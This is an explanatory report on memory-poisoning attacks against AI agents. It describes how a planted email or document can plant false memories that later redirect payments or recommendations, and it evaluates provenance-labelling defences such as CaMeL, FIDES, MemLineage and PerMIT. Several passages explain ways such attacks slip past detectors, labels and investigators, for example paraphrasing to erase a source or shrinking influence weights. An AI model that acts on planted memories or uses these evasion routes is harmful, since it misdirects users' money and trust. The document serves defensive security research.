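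These reports document only one purpose for memory attacks in real use, commercial promotion, but they don't establish how much more common it is than theft. Microsoft's collection includes only promotional prompts by definition, and the surveys of the web looked at injection in general. Promotion may also be easier to find, because a company that wants to be recommended has to put its prompt where many people will click on it, while a thief can send a document to one firm.

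### Poisoned memory in July 2026 and later

Four research teams published attacks on AI agents over about ten days in July 2026. The attacks included poisoned memory and fake clicks that could start tasks in Claude for Chrome (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). At least two attacks on memory came out that month. One of them, GhostWriter, secretly plants false memories that influence an agent's later answers and actions (Pal, 2026, *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*).

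The other was MemGhost, which needs a single email. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on personal agents that read their users' mail, using a working mail server and inboxes that mixed the hostile email with ordinary ones. The attacker could not interact with the agent directly or try again. To succeed, the email had to make the agent store a false memory, leave no sign of this in the agent's visible reply, and affect a later session.

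The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built from Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on other agents and against several existing defences. Once these agents had saved an email's claims, they treated them as their own knowledge, which is the first assumption. People do use OpenClaw, but the researchers attacked their own installations, so this is a laboratory result with no victims. The attack is much more sophisticated than the crude text that Google found on websites.

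In August, Forcepoint published a made-up scenario to illustrate the threat of memory poisoning. Hidden text on a travel page leads an assistant to remember a fake emergency booking service, and the assistant recommends it a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. Forcepoint's post, Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, presents memory poisoning as an emerging type of attack. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* retells the scenario so vividly that a reader might mistake it for a real incident.

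In a laboratory test from September, *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) added a reminder to the agent's prompt to get the user's confirmation before saving outside rules or acting on stored ones that might disclose information. The agents saved fewer planted instructions, especially from images and PDFs. But when an instruction was already in memory, the reminder barely reduced the attack's success in later sessions. A vendor that blocks new writes therefore also has to deal with the memories its users already have.

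In November, IT Pro ran a feature on researchers' warnings about these attacks, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). Neither the feature nor the September test can show whether real attacks on memory took place that autumn.

### Why few victims would come to light

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost something because of a planted memory. This is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware, because victims and their security firms often find a malicious program, but a stored prompt attack leaves much less to find.

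Suppose the real supplier complains that nobody has paid, and the owner looks at the session in which the assistant made the payment. It contains the owner's request, a note in the assistant's own words and a successful transfer. The hostile document was in another session three weeks earlier. Unless the system recorded where the note came from, the payment log has no link to that session. Amazon's platform can log every prompt and trace the use of tools and memory, but an investigator would still have to work out which earlier session to check. The owner might well conclude that the assistant had made a mistake, or that somebody had hacked the supplier's email.

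Many users would never notice the attack. In the attack on the travel chatbot, the victim received a correct booking. In *MemHarmBench*'s laboratory tests, the agent adopted the planted rule, completed the user's task and showed no anomaly that the judge noticed in 55.71% of the cases where the rule could take effect, averaged over four configurations. Zhang and colleagues add that personal agents usually hide their tool calls and that few users inspect the memory files. Some agents also read email in the background and notify the user only when something seems important.

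The searches for attacks would also miss some cases. Google looked for typical phrases, and Microsoft advises security teams to look for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember". The supplier's bank details would match neither. Such a line would also probably arrive in private email or a shared document, which a public web archive doesn't include.

If one victim in ten notices the harm, one in ten of those traces it to a planted memory, and one in ten of those makes it public, a thousand victims would produce about one public case, and a few hundred would most likely produce none. These rates are invented for illustration.

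The lack of reported victims is stronger evidence against large thefts than against slightly biased recommendations. Large payments to the wrong account get noticed because the intended recipients ask for their money, and some bank or insurer would probably have traced a wave of such thefts to the assistants by now. A person whose assistant recommends a slightly worse accountant has no missing payment to alert them.

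## Designs that record sources and limit what stored text can do

The assistant would need two things to refuse the supplier's false account number: a record that the number came from a stranger's document, and a rule against making payments based on such documents. Guard models and detectors such as DeFuse provide neither, because they judge a text by its appearance. The labels that Zhan and colleagues added to notes provide the record, but the model still has to follow the rule. A stricter approach also enforces the rule with ordinary code.

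### Labels that follow the text

Computer scientists developed this approach, information-flow control, in the 1970s. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines it as a set of labels, an order that determines which way information may flow, a function that gives each item its label, and a check before information moves.

Labels can track secrecy or trustworthiness, as *SPA* (2026) explains. Confidentiality labels keep private data from people who shouldn't have it. Integrity labels keep unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs, which is what the supplier case calls for. Let 1 mean trusted and 0 mean untrusted. Text $y$ that somebody derives from sources $x_1,\dots,x_n$ gets the least trusted label among them:

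$$\ell(y)=\min\{\ell(x_1),\dots,\ell(x_n)\}$$

Each tool has a required label $r_i$ for each argument $a_i$, and the harness runs the call only if $\ell(a_i)\ge r_i$ for every argument.

| Item | Derived from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request for a summary | | 1 |
| Supplier's document | | 0 |
| Summary | Request and document | 0 |
| Assistant's note | Summary | 0 |
| Owner's request to pay £400, three weeks later | | 1 |
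| Amount in the payment call | Request to pay | 1 |
| Account number in the payment call | Note | 0 |

The payment tool requires an account number with label 1, so the harness refuses the call regardless of how the assistant worded the note or whether the document contained a command. If the owner checks with the supplier and types the new number, that number has label 1 and the payment goes through.

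A system that followed these rules would rely on none of the three design assumptions. The note keeps the document's label even though the assistant wrote it, the system runs the check when the payment is made, and delivering the note through the memory tool can't raise its label. The main difficulty with this design is working out the labels.

### How one page lowers a whole session

The table lists the sources of each item, but as with taint propagation, a harness usually can't tell which parts of the context a model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this problem labelling granularity. The safe approach is to assume that the model used everything, and to give both the whole context and whatever the model writes next the lowest label of anything in the context.

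Suppose the owner asks the assistant to look up train times on a public website, and then to pay the rent to an account number that the owner types. The web page has label 0, so the context's label drops to 0. The account number in the payment call is the model's output, so it also gets label 0, and the harness blocks the payment even though the page contained nothing about rent or payments.

Memory makes this worse. Any note the assistant saves later in that session also gets a 0, even if it records the owner's own words, and a later session that loads the note starts at 0. If the harness loads the whole memory every time, one such note makes every later session start at 0 until somebody removes it.

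In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) compared labelling the whole context with checking each argument separately. They used 13 scripted tasks in which the agent had both trusted and untrusted text in its context and had to do something sensitive, such as make a transfer. Labelling the whole context stopped all 13 tasks. Checking each argument blocked every value the attacker had supplied and still let the agent complete nine tasks. But a system can check arguments separately only if it knows where each one came from.

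### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) gets this information by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. A privileged model, which receives the request but not the invoice, writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment. An interpreter then runs the program.

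When the program needs information from the invoice, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the invoice and returns an account number. The interpreter stores the number in a variable, together with a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before the payment, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the call's arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists. It can still make the quarantined model return the wrong number, and separating the two models doesn't stop that number from reaching the payment tool. A false invoice can have the same result without a hidden instruction, and in both cases only the policy protects the owner.

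CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It turns the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take, and a standard verification tool tests the diagram against rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

or in words, at every step on every path, if the plan sends money, then neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the offending path and can try to repair the plan, before any tool has run.

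But people normally pay an invoice by copying the number from it. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking. Another 22 failed in both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model might fix those, but it would help with the blocked tasks only if it found a plan that the policies allowed.

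Fixed plans also suit some work badly. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks on which CaMeL completed nothing useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, such as exceptions that change the order of execution.

Microsoft's FIDES (2025) is more flexible. Its planner tracks labels as it works step by step, but the system can hide selected tool results from the planner so that they don't lower the label of its context. According to Jiang and colleagues, the planner can also have a quarantined model inspect hidden text and return an answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker much less influence than a paragraph does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports that the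 system completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely with "a modest loss in utility".

### Whether the labels survive the session

CaMeL and FIDES check a value when the agent uses it, and they base the check on the value's source rather than on the component that delivered it. They therefore don't rely on the second or third assumption within a single run. This does not extend to memory kept between runs. Ouyang and Hou note that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends.

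In the supplier case, the first session would go well and the assistant would save its note. Three weeks later, a memory tool would return the note, and the note's label would depend on how the developer had classified that tool. No single label works for the whole memory, because it contains text from both the owner and the attacker. Trusting all of it would let the attacker get paid, while trusting none of it would stop the assistant from using payment details that the owner saved.

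In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) tested a defence in the style of CaMeL and FIDES that treated memory as trusted. Directly planted text led to the attacker's action in 84% of runs, the same rate as with no defence. This defence was bound to fail because it was built on the first assumption, that memory can be trusted. Jiang and colleagues rightly object that the result concerns one configuration and doesn't show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail.

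Newer systems store the labels. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, saves each file's label next to the file in the file system. A later command or session that opens the file also receives its label, and anything the command produces receives the combined label of all its inputs. For an agent whose memory is a folder of files, this would carry the document's label into the note and on to the payment. Unnecessary restrictions would also persist across sessions, because Flowsh treats every input as a possible influence on the output. SPA similarly applies planning before reading to agents that persist across requests.

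### Four defences on four kinds of memory

*Trojan Hippo Bench* compares simpler defences and measures the drawbacks of each. Its agent is an email assistant. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant reads and may save in some form. After 100 harmless sessions, the user mentions something private, such as their tax affairs, and the attack succeeds if the assistant emails the details to the attacker. An automated search rewrites the attack for each combination of memory system and defence.

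The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate over 60 runs, and the second is the average success rate on seven kinds of legitimate tasks with no attack present.

| Defence | List of saved facts | Mem0 | Searchable history | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Store only the user's messages | | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
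| Store nothing once the agent has read email | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | |
| Label memories and block sending | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

The length limit did not protect the list of saved facts, because the search found attacks short enough to fit within the limit. The supplier's name and account number would also fit.

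Some legitimate tasks fail completely under these defences, which the averages don't show. An assistant that stores nothing after reading email can't remember anything from those sessions, including what the user told it. Under the labelling policy, it can't read the inbox and send a reply in the same session without manual help, which is most of what people want from an email assistant. Storing only the user's messages is less disruptive, but the assistant then forgets its own suggestions. With the searchable history, Gemini's success at recalling them fell from 95% to 25%, but with Mem0, success on some other tasks rose by 42 percentage points because the memory contained less clutter. In the researchers' analysis, the ban on storing after email works better for people who mostly want things remembered, and storing only user messages works better for people who mostly write replies.

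Either storage rule would have kept the supplier's note out of memory, provided the assistant fetched the document with a tool the rule covers and the owner didn't paste it into the chat.

The labelling policy has a short proof. Reading email marks the session, anything the agent saves in a marked session is also marked, and retrieving a marked memory marks the new session. The harness blocks sending in any marked session, so retrieving the planted text disables the sending tool that the attack needs. The proof assumes that every mark is passed on, so it doesn't cover an agent that copies marked content into an unmarked memory. It also covers only the tools on the blocked list, so payments would have to be on that list to be covered.

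Jiang and colleagues later ran the same policy with other models, and attacks on GLM-5 succeeded 10% of the time with two of the memory types. The proof rules this out for any system that follows the policy, so part of that set-up probably didn't follow it. A deployed product could also depart from a proved design.

### Records of what a note came from

MemLineage keeps a family tree for memories. Each entry has a writer, a signature and a list of parents, which are the items in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent $p$ of an entry $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the entry. Entries also have a risk level, from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside text. A new entry takes the highest risk among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

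$$\mathrm{risk}(c)=\max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c)>\tau\,]\cdot \mathrm{risk}(p)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The supplier's document has risk 3, so the assistant's note also has risk 3 unless its weight falls below the threshold. A gate in front of sensitive tools then blocks them from using the account number in the note, although the assistant may still mention the note in conversation.

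Ouyang and Hou tested a similar case, in which the agent summarised a vendor's document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex and no defence, the agent made the unwanted tool call in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, although with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%.

The weights are the weak point. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which brings back some of the over-restriction. Another method has a second model estimate the weights, but these can shrink as the agent rewrites its own notes. If the first estimate is 0.9 and each further rewriting multiplies it by 0.7, the fifth weight is

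$$0.9\times 0.7^4\approx 0.22$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the document's label disappears at that step. When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted, so an attacker can gain full trust for the entry by getting the second model to underestimate the document's influence. An operator can choose to refuse sensitive actions based on entries without parents. In the researchers' tests, this closed one gap but also blocked a reminder that the user had saved directly.

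Louck's tests included a defence modelled on MemLineage. Planted text got past it when the agent paraphrased the text or when a trusted tool repeated it. Three such methods of disguising a source succeeded 47% of the time on average. The defence therefore removes the first assumption only as long as its record of sources is complete.

MemLineage can also repair a call. If the agent proposes an attacker's account number and a trusted bill contains a different one, the gate substitutes the number from the bill. On six AgentDojo banking cases, with an agent deliberately made easy to deceive, successful attacks fell from six to none and completed tasks rose from two to four. In the supplier case, the money would go to the old account. If the supplier really had changed accounts, the payment might bounce, but that is much better than paying the attacker.

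### Why a signature is not enough

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key approved a text and that nobody has changed it since. In a hash chain, each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old record breaks every later link. A memory with both is not necessarily safe.

But the assistant wrote the supplier's note itself, on the day the log shows, and nobody has altered it. The assistant would sign the note with its own key, and the signature would correctly show that the note is authentic, even though the account number in it is false.

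In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, signatures alone stopped the attack in which an outsider without a registered key inserted entries. They failed to stop the other two attacks, in which the agent itself saved the poisoned text. Louck found that removing the hash chain from a complete defence changed neither attack success nor useful work.

Signatures still help, because an attacker who gets into the store can't change a note's label from untrusted to trusted without breaking the signature. After a theft, a log that nobody can edit undetected would also help an investigator trace the payment back to the document. However, a signature can't establish that the original label was correct.

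### Fixing authority when the text is saved

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, sets a memory's authority from the channel it arrived through, and no later rewording can raise it. A note that the agent derives from a web page stays untrusted. The output of a trusted tool is also untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were, because otherwise an attacker could make a false claim trusted by passing it through the tool.

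Untrusted information can still be useful, so the system can act on it if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that particular action. For the new bank details, the sources might be the firm's supplier register and the bank. Web pages with the same number would not count as confirmation, even if there were ten of them.

Across eight models, none of 192 attacks succeeded in any of the four categories tested, so the true rate in each is probably below 2%. The design allowed every legitimate action that two sources had confirmed and sent every unconfirmed action, including legitimate ones, to the user. When Louck removed the labels that are fixed when text is saved, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. When the confirmation rule was removed, still no attacks succeeded, but completed work fell from 96% to 77%.

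Louck also used a computer to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the design, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A further argument, done partly by hand, extends the result to larger systems. All of this assumes that the system identifies the channel correctly when it saves the text.

TMA-NM restricts an assistant's actions but not its answers, so a planted note can still lead it to recommend a bad accountant. Microsoft found companies using memory attacks to bias assistants' recommendations.

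### What PerMIT's theorems prove

PerMIT goes further and stops the planning model from reading untrusted memory at all. It treats all tool outputs and anything the user pastes as untrusted, which closes the gap left by role labels. The planning model gets only a handle, a reference number that reveals nothing about the text. A quarantined reader can search the untrusted store and write summaries, but it has no tools, and its summaries stay untrusted.

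In the supplier case, the assistant could show the owner a summary without its planning model reading the document. Three weeks later, the planning model would request the supplier's account number from the reader, receive a handle, and pass the handle to the payment tool. A gate would then show the owner the exact number, where it came from and what the owner had asked for. If the owner accepted, PerMIT would save a new copy of the number approved for use in payments and leave the original untrusted.

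Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. Under the first, Action Integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user accepted, character for character, for that tool. This holds for runs of any length and any attack within their threat model. The proof assumes that labels reflect the true source, that stored text never changes, that the display is faithful, and that a person who accepts a value intends it for the named tool.

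These assumptions don't require the value to be true. If an owner believes the supplier's document, reads the number on the screen and accepts it, all of the assumptions hold, but the money still goes to the attacker.

The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. The user types the same things in both, and the starting state, random choices and timing match, but the untrusted text may differ in any way. Let $D$ be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and $B$ the agent's observable behaviour. Then

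$$D(\rho_1)=D(\rho_2)\ \Rightarrow\ B(\rho_1)=B(\rho_2)$$

If the user sees and decides the same things, the agent does the same things. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through something the user sees or decides. The theorem holds even if the user decides unwisely, and the displayed text can still be harmful.

The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked both theorems for the single-user case. The full treatment of batches of tool calls and the system for sharing memories between users have only written proofs. Lean also can't show that the installed software behaves like the model in the proof.

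Acceptance also covers more than an owner might expect. It is tied only to a value and a tool, so it holds whatever the amount, purpose, date or other details of the call. If the owner once accepts an account number for a £20 refund, the assistant may later use it for a £20,000 invoice without asking. Louck's authorisations cover one specific payment and then expire, which is safer but means asking the owner more often.

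In tests with four models, no attack from Trojan Hippo Bench succeeded against PerMIT when a language model made the gate's decisions. This is limited evidence for the gate, because only 0–10% of attacks succeeded when the gate accepted everything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a defence. The theorems are a better reason for confidence. With perfect decisions at the gate, the effect on legitimate tasks varied by model. GPT-5.4 completed 89% of them, compared with 99% for an undefended agent with a searchable history, while the other three models did better with PerMIT than without it. Those gains shouldn't be attributed to the gate, because PerMIT also retrieves text differently.

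### Asking the user

Several of these designs end by requesting the user's approval, and the timing of that request matters. Some systems could request it before saving a memory. On the day of the summary, the owner would be asked to approve a note that the supplier has a new account, and it would be natural to agree, since the document does contain that claim. Approval at this stage catches strange instructions, but it leaves the second assumption in place, because the system then treats approval to store the claim as approval to pay based on it. PerMIT and TMA-NM request approval just before the payment.

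Someone who has approved a hundred legitimate payments may not read the next request closely. PerMIT's gate required between 98 and 125 decisions over 120 harmless checks, or about one per check. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how much effort these decisions would take a person or how often a person would be fooled. Language models could make the decisions instead, but they wrongly rejected between 8% and 32% of the harmless requests.

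PerMIT reduces questions to users by letting them rely on other people's approvals. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut the number of required approvals by 38%. The approach would work for a tip on fixing a phone, which many people can check, but would be of little use for one supplier's bank details.

Improving the approval question may help more than asking fewer questions. AAprompt that only asks "Approve payment?" invites a reflexive answer. The owner has a real chance of noticing the fraud if the gate shows that the number came from an emailed document and that the last six payments went elsewhere. This still depends on PerMIT's assumption that the display is faithful, which would have failed in the attack on Claude Dispatch.

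### What deletion has to reach

Suppose the owner discovers the fraud and deletes the note. The account number is still in the payment record and the document in the inbox, and it may now also be in a summary of the month's work and a skill for paying suppliers.

A family tree like MemLineage's shows where to look. If $x$ is the bad entry, the operator has to examine

$$\{x\}\cup\{y:\ \text{a chain of derivations leads from } x \text{ to } y\}$$

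It makes sense to follow weak links here as well as strong ones, since checking an extra note takes little effort. Some items on the list should be repaired rather than deleted. A monthly summary with one false line and forty true ones is worth rebuilding from its other sources, and a skill may only need a corrected step.

Without such a record, the owner can search for the account number, which would find most copies. A planted preference or rule is much harder to find this way, because each rewrite may have changed the wording. The owner's only other option is to restore the memory from before the document arrived, which deletes every legitimate note added since then.

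MemLineage and PerMIT both leave gaps when a memory is deleted or disputed. When an operator deletes an entry in MemLineage, the log keeps the original's fingerprint and adds a signed marker with the reason. This preserves the history, but the marker names only that entry, not its descendants. In PerMIT, deleting the untrusted original leaves the copy that the owner accepted, and that copy still has permission for payments. If other users dispute a shared memory, PerMIT stops new users from relying on the community's approval, but earlier personal approvals remain valid.

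### False facts from trusted sources

Labels record where a statement came from, and even a reliable source can contain false information. A fraudster might phone the firm's bookkeeper and persuade them to change an account number in the firm's own register. The assistant reads the register through a trusted tool, the number gets label 1, and the payment satisfies the policy. CaMeL, FIDES and MemLineage would detect nothing unusual if the operator had classed the register as trusted. PerMIT would still ask the owner, because it treats no tool as trusted, but the screen would show the firm's own register as the source. If the owner typed in the number from a forged letter, PerMIT wouldn't ask.

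TMA-NM's two-source rule offers some protection when the number first arrives from outside, because a fraudster would have to corrupt both sources. It offers none here, because a value that comes straight from a trusted register needs no confirmation. The two sources also may not be independent. If the bookkeeper entered the wrong number in the register and the accounting system copied it overnight, the two records would match even though both are wrong.
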